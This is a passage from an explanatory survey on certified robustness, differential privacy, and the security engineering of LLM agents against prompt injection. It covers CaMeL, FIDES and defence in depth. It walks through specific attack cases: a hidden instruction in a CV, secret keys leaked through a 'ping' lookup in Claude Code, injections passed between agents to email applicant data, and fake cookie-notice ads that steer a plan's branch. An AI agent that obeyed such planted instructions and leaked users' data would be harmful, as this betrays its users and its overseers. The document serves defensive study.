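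Verification is difficult because each unit can be on or off, so every extra unit doubles the number of combinations. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the problem is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. The first verifier that Goodfellow and Papernot describe handled fewer than a dozen hidden units. By 2019, according to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods could handle networks with about 100,000 units, but only if the networks were trained in a way that made them less capable. Other verifiers are faster because they may decline to answer, even when the model is robust.

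### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network. It takes any classifier f and builds a new classifier g, which answers by majority vote:

1. Make many copies of the input x, and add fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy.
2. Run f on all the copies.
3. Return the most common answer.
4. From the votes, estimate a lower bound pA on the probability of the winning answer and an upper bound pB on the probability of any other answer.

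Cohen and colleagues proved that g then gives the same answer for every change to x smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is again the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. Suppose that σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01. The two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.33 and −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The proof works because changing x moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so f receives mostly the same pictures and the vote can't shift much. With two classes, the worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. After a move of size d, the winner's share of the vote is still at least

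Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In the example, a change of size 1 could reduce the winner's share from 99% to 63%, and it takes a change of 1.16 to reduce it to 50%.

The certified radius is closely related to Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to the nearest error in a linear model. Smoothing replaces a network's answer with the vote, which turns the same distance into a guarantee for any network, however irregular its boundaries. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the votes alone.

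The theorem needs no assumptions about f, so it applies to networks of any size. But nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly, and estimating them takes many runs. With 10,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote shows only that pA is at least 0.9993, which limits R to about 3.2σ. A larger σ raises that limit, but the added noise hides more of the picture. According to *RRISE* (2026), which proposes training a second network to predict the votes, Cohen and colleagues' procedure used up to 100,000 copies per photograph. Certifying 50,000 photographs that way takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

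### Networks with limited sensitivity

Another method needs only one run of the model and involves no chance. It uses the model's scores for the possible answers. A *Lipschitz constant* L is a limit on how fast those scores can change:

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖,

where F(x) is the list of scores. If the highest score exceeds the second highest by a margin m, no change smaller than m/(L√2) can alter the answer. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.35.

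A large margin guarantees little if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues show a picture on which an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, yet changing the picture by about 0.07 eliminated the margin. A network with a bounded Lipschitz constant had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same picture. Designers of such networks build each layer so that it cannot increase the distance between two inputs, which guarantees that L is at most 1 for the whole network.

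### The best results so far

Researchers report *certified accuracy*, the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate at a given radius. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) used smoothing with a 552-million-parameter network that removes the noise before an 87-million-parameter classifier classifies the picture. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, using 2 billion parameters for ImageNet and 512 million for CIFAR-10.

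| Work | Pictures | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.5 | 79% | 74% |
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | 1 | 57% | 37% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | ImageNet | 1 | 79% | 64% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | ImageNet | 3 | 68% | 29% |
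| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |

Smoothing has improved a lot since 2019 and is well ahead on ImageNet. But Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 photographs, so their 64% could easily be off by nine points. Hu and colleagues' certificates don't depend on sampling, and accuracy was still rising as they made their networks larger.

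The radii are small. The attack that reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier to 0.7% accuracy changed each of a picture's 3,072 numbers by up to 8 levels out of 255, which can add up to a distance of 1.74. If all 3,072 numbers change by the same amount, a radius of 0.14 covers changes of less than one level each. Hu and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 radius, 0.42, covers about two levels each, with a certified accuracy of 55.8%. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that a mismatch between the defender's measure of distance and the attacker's can give a false sense of security.

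### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate proves that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A program that labeled every picture a frog would qualify for a certificate of unlimited radius, because its answer would never change. Certified accuracy excludes wrong answers by checking them against the labels on the test pictures. The pictures a model receives in use have no labels, so its wrong answers can't be excluded this way.

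Cullen and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, an adversarial example can itself be certified. Suppose a picture has a certified radius of 0.5. If the attacker could only have changed it by less than 0.5, the model would have given the original the same answer, so the attack made no difference. But an attacker who changed it by 2 may have moved it well inside a region where the model's answer is wrong but just as stable. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker by revealing where not to search.

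The program that computes certificates can also be faulty. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the standard code for an earlier method while writing a formally verified certifier. In one demonstration, that code certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded far more often than the certificates allowed. One common mistake is to estimate L with a procedure that approaches the true value from below. If the procedure stops early, the estimate is too small and the certified radius is too large.

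### Certificates for language models

Most large language models are *transformers*, which use a mechanism called attention to relate different parts of a text. Attention has no Lipschitz constant, because its output can change arbitrarily fast as its input changes. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of other image networks. Smoothing still works, but for text it replaces or hides random *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. The radius is then the number of tokens an attacker may change.

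In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certified detectors that flag harmful requests. The average certified radius was 2.02 tokens for a detector based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It was 6.41 for one based on the smaller Llama-3-8B, but only against an attacker who changes tokens in a fixed stretch at the end of the request. A prompt injection can easily be dozens of words long. The certificates also cover only the detector's verdict on a request, not what a chatbot will write.

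Larger radii would cause a different problem. "How do I kill a process?" is an ordinary question about computers, but changing one word can turn it into a request for help with murder. A detector that must give both questions the same verdict will be wrong about one of them. A small enough change to a picture, by contrast, almost never alters the right answer.

Some certificates depend on assumptions about the attacks. The SmoothLLM defence makes random changes to the characters of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once k or more characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, since the success of real jailbreaks declines gradually as more characters change. It proposes assuming only that jailbreaks fail with high probability. This is more realistic, but an attacker can still look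 for a jailbreak that survives the changes, which the guarantee would not cover.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide random parts of the user's text while keeping the fixed parts of the prompt, and certify the result against changes to a limited number of tokens. They report that their method cut the success rate of one family of attacks on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. That figure is a test result, so it covers only the attacks they tried, whereas the certificate covers every attack that stays within the token limit.

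### Accurate models that leak

Differential privacy protects the people whose data a developer uses for training, which accuracy doesn't do. Suppose the training data include an email with someone's name and phone number. If a user types the beginning of that email, a language model's most accurate prediction of the rest includes the real phone number, which is a breach of confidentiality.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma models for this kind of leak by giving each model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checking whether it produced the next 50. All the models trained in the ordinary way reproduced some of the text exactly or almost exactly.

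### Differential privacy

Let M be a training procedure, including its random choices, and let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-*differentially private* if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

S could be the set of models that complete the email with the real phone number. Training on the email can then change the probability of getting such a model by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Since the inequality holds for every S, it covers everything an attacker might do with the finished model, including reading its parameters.

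If we ignore δ, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that a person's record was in the data by at most e^ε.

| ε | e^ε | Most that a 50% suspicion can become | Most that a 1% suspicion can become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

An ε of 10 therefore guarantees very little, although the actual leak may be much smaller than the limit.

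Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing the training algorithm. At each step, the modified algorithm calculates how every example would shift the model's parameters, limits the size of each shift, and adds random noise to the total. The limit prevents any one example from having a large effect, and the noise hides the effect that remains.

Differential privacy has also contributed to certified robustness. Cohen and colleagues credit Lecuyer and colleagues with proving the first guarantee for smoothing, using inequalities from differential privacy research. In smoothing, the noise hides a small change to a picture rather than a change to the training data.

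### A language model with a privacy guarantee

When Google released VaultGemma in 2025, it was the largest open model pre-trained entirely with differential privacy. It has 1 billion parameters, and its guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10. Sinha and colleagues found no memorised text in it, though they did find some in Gemma 2, which was trained on the same mixture of data.

The guarantee made VaultGemma much less accurate. The table compares it with an ordinary model of about the same size and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

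| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. The loss is greatest in general knowledge, perhaps because many facts appear in only a few training texts and private training limits what a model can learn from so few.

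*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that VaultGemma also makes more factual errors when it generates text. On material from Wikipedia, it averaged 22.0 for factual accuracy, compared with 26.6 to 29.3 for three ordinary Gemma models. None of the three is a perfect comparison, because Gemma 3 is the same size but was trained on different data, and Gemma 2 was trained on the same mixture but is twice as large.

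VaultGemma's guarantee is also limited to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, rather than all of one person's data. Some documents appeared in the training data up to seven times. For a sequence that appears seven times, the guarantee weakens to an ε of 14, which raises the bound e^ε to about 1.2 million. The theorem gives practically no protection to a person whose address is on a hundred web pages. This is partly deliberate, since a model has to learn what many texts have in common.

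Some developers apply differential privacy only to fine-tuning, which takes less compute. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised personal details during pre-training.

### Whether attackers keep to small changes

A certificate is useful against an attacker who has to keep changes small. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that real attackers seldom have to. One example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid. The pirate needs to get past software that compares streams with the original broadcast, but the viewers want to see the match and will put up with cropping, a wide border, or a recording of someone's television screen. These changes are enormous by the usual measure of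 distance, so a certificate for the original broadcast wouldn't cover them.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody could notice, and found no compelling example. The usual measure of a change's size is also a poor predictor of whether people will notice it. For example, moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large change.

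They then tested a defence for handwritten digit recognition that nobody had broken using the small changes it was designed to resist. When they altered only the background and left the digit clearly readable, the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also fooled the model, typically within six attempts, and required no knowledge of how it worked.

If a model gets some ordinary inputs wrong, an attacker may be able to submit unaltered inputs until one fools it. A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs can make this attack easier. For example, Hu and colleagues' ImageNet model for radius 1 gets 59% of unaltered photographs wrong.

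Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, disagreed with part of this in the paper itself. He argued that the number of errors matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them, and use them against other models. He thought developers should estimate how often attackers will appear and use that to weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack. For example, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier is less accurate than the ordinary one on unaltered pictures, but makes fewer mistakes overall once attacks make up more than about 9% of the inputs.

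This calculation is better than looking at either score alone, but the 9% depends on attackers making only small changes. It also depends on the share of attacks staying fixed, and attackers may send more of them to a model that they can fool.

Another argument for studying small changes is that a secure model should at least withstand them. If a change of size 0.1 can fool a model, an attacker with more freedom can fool it too. Goodfellow and his colleagues originally proposed small changes as a toy problem for a similar reason, hoping that solutions would carry over to more realistic attacks. Gilmer and colleagues report that, by 2018, the solutions did not seem to carry over.

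Cullen and colleagues accept in principle that partial protection is better than none, but they fear that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other precautions, and that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". This is a good reason to publish the radius and the measure of distance with every certificate, but not to reject certificates, since a buyer who understands the limits still gains something from them.

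### Inputs that nobody can list

Even if attackers made only small changes, somebody would have to decide which inputs need a guarantee. The makers of a road-sign reader want a guarantee against small changes to every sign their cars will pass, but Goodfellow and Papernot point out that nobody can list all such inputs in advance. A model can compute a certificate for each picture as it arrives, but some pictures won't get one, and the makers can't know beforehand which ones.

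Certified accuracy is still an average over a test set. A score of 64% means that for about two-thirds of pictures from the same source, the model answers correctly and no small change to the picture can alter its answer, but an attacker who can choose the starting picture will choose one from the remaining third.

The shape of the protected region is also somewhat arbitrary. Researchers use small, regular regions because people agree that everything inside them should get the same answer. The set of all pictures of a stop sign is much larger and has no simple shape. Goodfellow and Papernot conclude that verifying a model first requires defining the inputs it should handle correctly, so the problem of the missing specification remains.

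### Requirements without a formal statement

Some requirements for a language model are easy to state exactly, such as that its output must follow a certain file format or never contain a particular password. But there is no agreed formal definition of what it means for a model to be honest, helpful or harmless, or to do what its user intended. Brau and colleagues write that certifying even a classifier's correctness would require access to the truth when the model answers, and that "no current paradigm comes close".

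Resistance to prompt injection has the same difficulty. One could require noninterference, meaning that nothing in an email can affect what an agent does. This requirement is precise, but an agent that met it couldn't answer the email or add a meeting mentioned in it to a calendar. The agent has to use some of what it reads and ignore the rest, and the right choice depends on the task. If an email says "Send the report to Anna", that may be an attack if the user asked for a summary, but an instruction to follow if the user asked the agent to deal with the email.

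## Which ideas of security engineering carry over to trained models

Nobody can prove that an agent will ignore every malicious email, but its makers can limit the harm it does when it obeys one. Engineers have long built secure systems from parts they don't trust. Designers of operating systems, for example, assume that any program may be hostile, so they have the operating system control which files each program can open.

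Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder collected the main rules for building secure systems in 1975. In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) worked out what each rule would mean for a trained model. Most of the research then was about classifiers. Developers have since connected language models to email accounts and computers, and prompt injection has become the hardest test of the rules.

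### Threat models and open designs

A threat model for an ordinary program starts with its entry points, the places where an attacker can supply input. A web server's programmers are suspicious of requests because they come from strangers, but the server doesn't follow instructions in documents it merely stores. An agent can follow instructions in any document it reads, so every such document is an entry point. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, assumes an attacker who controls some of the web pages, files or tool outputs that the agent reads. This attacker needs no access to the model's parameters.

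OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a way to find where an agent is open to attack. An attack needs both a *source*, through which the attacker can influence the agent, and a *sink*, an ability that is dangerous in the wrong context. An assistant that reads email from strangers has a source. If it can also send data to outside addresses, it has a sink, and its makers should expect someone to send an email that tries to make it leak data.

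Saltzer and Schroeder also held that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. This is similar to *Kerckhoffs's principle* in cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Papernot gives two reasons to apply this to models. First, an insider may leak the model, or someone may extract it from a device that runs it. Second, an attacker who can only send queries can train a substitute on the answers, develop attacks against it, and then use them on the original.

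Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public, is hard to apply to a trained model because a model has nothing like a key. Someone whose cryptographic key leaks can replace it and keep the design, but someone whose model parameters leak has to train another model, which may well share the first one's weaknesses. Differential privacy is a rare case in machine learning that fully satisfies the principle, since its guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows.

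### Why SQL injection has a cure

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection. Suppose a shop's website looks up a customer's orders like this:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
```

If the customer types `Ann`, the database returns Ann's orders. An attacker types `x' OR '1'='1` instead, and the condition becomes

```sql
WHERE customer = 'x' OR '1'='1'
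```

The attacker's first quotation mark ends the name early, and the rest becomes part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns everybody's orders.

The cure is a *parameterised query*, which sends the command and the name separately:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", [name])
```

The database now treats whatever the attacker types as a name, even if it looks like a command. The programmer doesn't have to recognise malicious names, because no name can change the structure of the command.

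In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against expecting a cure for prompt injection like the one for SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a language model to score a CV included in the prompt. A candidate hides an instruction to approve the CV in its text. A database can enforce a separation between instructions and data, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far and has no separate place for instructions. Many experienced security professionals overlook this difference and assume that the two attacks work the same way. Developers can mark the CV as data, or train the model to pay less attention to commands inside it, but neither method enforces the separation.

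David C prefers to compare the model to a *confused deputy*, a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection does damage if it leads a company to trust a product that promises to stop prompt injection, and so to give an agent too much access. SQL injection became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their applications.

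Another difference is that a database never needs to run a customer's name as a command, while an agent often should follow instructions it finds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example of an agent that learns how to use a service by reading its documentation.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

The principle of *least privilege* is that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its job. Android, for example, stops one app from reading another's files. Papernot suggested that a machine learning system could lose access to its training data once training is over. An agent's most important privileges are its tools. David C advises developers to plan as if an attacker could use those tools directly, and passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from someone should have no more privileges than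 that person has. Under this rule, an assistant reading an email from a stranger could not search the owner's other messages, because the stranger can't.

*Complete mediation* means checking every request against the security policy. The component that does the checking is called a *reference monitor*. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a failure of complete mediation in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asked for the user's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran `ping` without asking. `ping` tests whether another computer is reachable, and it first looks up the computer's name on the internet. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and include them in that name, and the lookup would then send them to the attacker's server.

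Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a phone app. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and the user can approve them at installation. An agent gets a new job with every request, so a person or program has to work out which permissions "sort out my travel" requires. A general rule such as "do not share sensitive data" doesn't help much, because no formal policy language defines "sensitive". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes translating such sentences into formal policies and verifying the translation, but treats this as an open research problem. A second language model could make the decisions instead, but an attacker might fool it too.

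People also have little incentive to keep permissions tight. Lampson observed that too little access stops people from working, so they complain at once, while too much access goes unnoticed until an audit or an obvious attack. The same is likely true of agents.

### Designs that expect the model to be fooled

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the strict principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six ways to build agents that come close to meeting this principle.

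| Design | How it works | What it leaves open or gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The agent can do nothing that isn't on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | A malicious calendar entry can still change the text of an email that the plan sends |
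| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only, say, yes or no | A malicious file can still get itself counted as an invoice |
| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never sees untrusted text, and another reads that text but has no tools | The text can still corrupt the second model's answers |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program in advance, which may ask other models to process text | The text can still corrupt the values that the program uses |
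| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The request can still affect earlier steps, such as a database search |

The last design protects against malicious users. For example, a customer might try to get a car dealer's chatbot to offer a huge discount. If the system turns the request into a database search and then deletes the request, the attempt never reaches the model that writes the quote.

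All six work by making the agent less general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because they think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. Google uses what it calls a "hybrid defense-in-depth strategy" for its agents. Willison, who proposed the dual LLM design in 2023, noted that Google avoids committing to the strict principle in its paper.

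### CaMeL on one task

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is the best-known version of the "code, then execute" design. Suppose a user writes, "Send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting." The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name, but other people can edit the notes. An ordinary agent would read them and then decide what to do, so a malicious line in the notes could change its decision.

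CaMeL divides the work between two models. The *privileged* model sees the user's request and a description of the tools, but never the notes. It writes a program, which in simplified form might look like this:

```python
notes    = find_file("notes of last meeting")
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
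document = find_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The *quarantined* model reads the notes and answers the two questions, but it has no tools. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program.

If an attacker adds a line to the notes that says to forward all the user's email to Mallory, the privileged model never sees it. The quarantined model may be fooled, but it can only return text, and the program has no step that forwards email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property *control-flow integrity*. The user's request and other trusted information determine which sequences of actions are possible, and untrusted text can't add new ones.

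A cleverer attacker might give Mallory's address as Bob's new one. The program would then run as planned and send Mallory the document. To prevent this, the interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a security policy before each tool call. If the policy restricts private documents to people with permission to read them, the interpreter blocks the email. But if the attacker replaces the document's name with that of another document Bob may read, the program sends Bob the wrong document without violating the policy.

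CaMeL's guarantee is therefore weaker than noninterference, which would have stopped the agent from using the notes at all. CaMeL resembles a parameterised query because the privileged model fixes the structure of the task before any untrusted text arrives, and the text can only supply values or choose between steps already in the program. The comparison with SQL injection is misleading about models, but the same defence partly works for the system around them. David C also recommends designs of this kind.

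### A small trusted computing base

Lampson explains that a system is perfectly secure only if every component of its trusted computing base has a specification strong enough to enforce the security policy, and meets that specification. This is easier to achieve with fewer components. The seL4 kernel was small enough for its developers to verify. A language model has billions of parameters and no complete specification, so it is very poorly suited to being part of a trusted computing base.

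*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as untrusted, just as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The trusted computing base then consists of the operating system, the sandbox that confines the agent, the policy and the reference monitor. CaMeL follows this approach only partly. Its quarantined model cannot call tools, but the user must still trust the privileged model to write a sensible program.

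The interpreter also has to work correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Garby and colleagues found a flaw in how it tracks untrusted information. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to false and changes it to true only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, `urgent` stays false and may keep its "trusted" label, even though the email's sender determined that value by leaving the word out. The interpreter can miss this because it tracks only the branch that ran. Still, the interpreter is an ordinary program, which people can repair and perhaps verify.

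### What the protection costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent, the *orchestrator*, gives jobs to several others. They adapted the tasks and attacks from AgentDojo and ran 949 attack scenarios on each model. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with separate channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
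| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but the attacks were fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading its score as general robustness. CaMeL's zeros are stronger evidence because their explanation doesn't depend on how the attacker words the injection. But the tests used no security policies, so they don't measure how well CaMeL stops attacks that only change values.

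All the attacks that got past CaMeL in the middle column exploited the gaps between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. One agent fetched the details from a database, where an attacker had planted an instruction to email them to an outside address. The instruction never reached the orchestrator's planning model, but the orchestrator's program pasted the summary, with the injection in it, into a request to a third agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and its planning model added a step that emailed the details to the attacker, so the system as a whole failed to provide the guarantee that each agent met individually.

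The remedy again resembles a parameterised query. The orchestrator sends an instruction such as "send the provided content to the recipient" and passes the content and the recipient through a separate channel that the other agent's planning model can't access. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text derived from a tool's output.

This protection makes agents less capable. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, which tests agents on managing industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. For the two strongest models, the loss was 13.4 points. Separate channels lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures happened because the agent committed to a plan too early, for instance when it learned only from a tool's output that it needed another step. A request like "do what Anna asks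 in her email" is an extreme example, since nobody can plan the steps without reading the email.

Planning ahead is even harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because it normally looks at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks. An unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 tasks. Of these, the protected version completed 31 at the first attempt and 62 within five attempts.

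Foerster and colleagues also found an attack that CaMeL doesn't stop, which they call *branch steering*. Many plans include a step to find and close a cookie notice, because so many websites have one. The attacker buys an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, and the agent clicks on it and lands on the attacker's website. Every action was in the plan, and it's hard to write a security policy against the attack because the action is only a click at certain coordinates, which don't show what is being clicked. Foerster and colleagues tried two extra checks, one based on the page's underlying code and one based on a second model's output, and found attacks that beat both.

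### Labels in working products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced that the company's toolkit for building agents now includes FIDES, a system that labels every piece of content as trusted or untrusted, and as public or private. The labels follow the content through tool calls.

Microsoft illustrates the idea with an attack on coding assistants connected to GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. A malicious user posts a request in a public project asking for information from a private one. If the assistant complies, it publishes that information as a comment. With labels, the system can detect that an untrusted request is about to send private content somewhere public, and a policy can forbid that combination even if no one recognises the request as malicious.

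Labels become less useful when a model reads many inputs at once. Nobody can yet tell which parts of a prompt influenced the answer, so the system has to assume that all of them did. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns of "label explosion", in which everything the agent produces soon carries every label. The policy then either blocks nearly everything or has to allow exceptions, and somebody must decide when an exception is safe.

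FIDES also uses more tokens than CaMeL if it has to consult the privileged model at every step. In Foerster and colleagues' tests on computer use, CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and FIDES used 29.6 times as many.

OpenAI uses a narrower check in ChatGPT, called Safe Url. It looks for attempts by the agent to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. When it finds one, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way.

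### Defence in depth

*Defence in depth* means using several safeguards so that an attacker has to get past all of them. A company might put a firewall around its network, a sandbox around each program, and checks inside each program. Lampson wrote that this offers no guarantees but seems to help in practice.

Layering safeguards helps most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a model obeys 10% of prompt injections and a detector misses 10%. If the failures are independent, only 1% of injections get past both. But an attacker who can test against the two together can search for injections that beat both, and may succeed far more than 1% of the time. Independence is also doubtful for two trained models because, as Papernot notes, different models often make mistakes on the same inputs.

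A trained model and a fixed rule are a better pair of defenses. OpenAI reports that most attacks on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and that Safe Url is meant for the attacks that do persuade it. A sentence that persuades the model doesn't change a rule about where data may go, although an attacker can still look for a case that the rule doesn't cover.

Human approval is a common last layer of defense, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that each extra confirmation request makes the agent less useful.

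### Patching

A programmer fixes a flaw in an ordinary program by changing the faulty lines and releasing a new version, but a trained model has no such lines, so its developers have to retrain it. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, OpenAI retrains its browser agent whenever its automated attacker finds a new kind of prompt injection, and uses records of the attack to improve monitoring and other safeguards.

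Training a model on known attacks is a sensible response, but it differs from a patch in two ways. The model learns from examples, so a variation of an attack that the examples don't cover may still work, as KataGo's developers discovered. Training also adjusts parameters that the model uses for everything else, so it may unintentionally change other behaviour.

The software around the model is easier to patch than the model itself. To close the hole in Claude Code, its developers could require approval for `ping`. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that removing a permission from a policy never allows something the policy used to forbid, if the enforcement works. No similar rule applies to retraining a model.

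Developers also need to know when an attack has happened. Saltzer and Schroeder suggested that a reliable record of break-ins can sometimes replace elaborate prevention. An attacker usually needs several attempts to perfect an injection, so David C recommends logging an agent's tool calls and investigating any that fail. Records and backups can help the owner undo unwanted changes, but they can't make stolen information secret again.

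### Security as a matter of cost

If no safeguard is perfect, the owner has to decide how much protection is enough. Lampson describes this as balancing the cost of protection against the risk of loss, where risk is the cost of recovering from a loss times the probability of that loss. Papernot concludes from this that practical security means raising the threshold for a successful attack. Lampson puts at least as much weight on punishment as on making every attack cost the attacker more than it gains.

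The earlier calculation of an attacker's profit, with N targets worth v each, a success rate of s and a search cost of C, can include punishment too. If the attacker has a probability q of suffering a punishment that costs F, the attack pays when

N · s · v > C + q · F.

Training a model to resist injections mainly lowers s and raises C. Least privilege lowers v. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service employee who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the employee, so its software limits the size of refunds. In the earlier example, the attacker gained $50 from each victim and broke even at 250 targets. A refund limit of $5 would raise the break-even point to 2,500 targets. The limit also applies to attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

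The calculation is less reassuring when q is close to zero, as it often is for someone who attacks from another country. It also holds only if the attacker wants money. A government that wants one person's email may accept a cost far above any market price, and Lampson notes that national security has no police or courts to punish attackers.

### Whether training can ever be enough

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. Its main evidence is the record of failed defences, first for image classifiers and then for language models. It supports making models more robust but argues that security should never depend on the model alone. One advantage of a policy is that people can read it, check it and see why it blocked an action.

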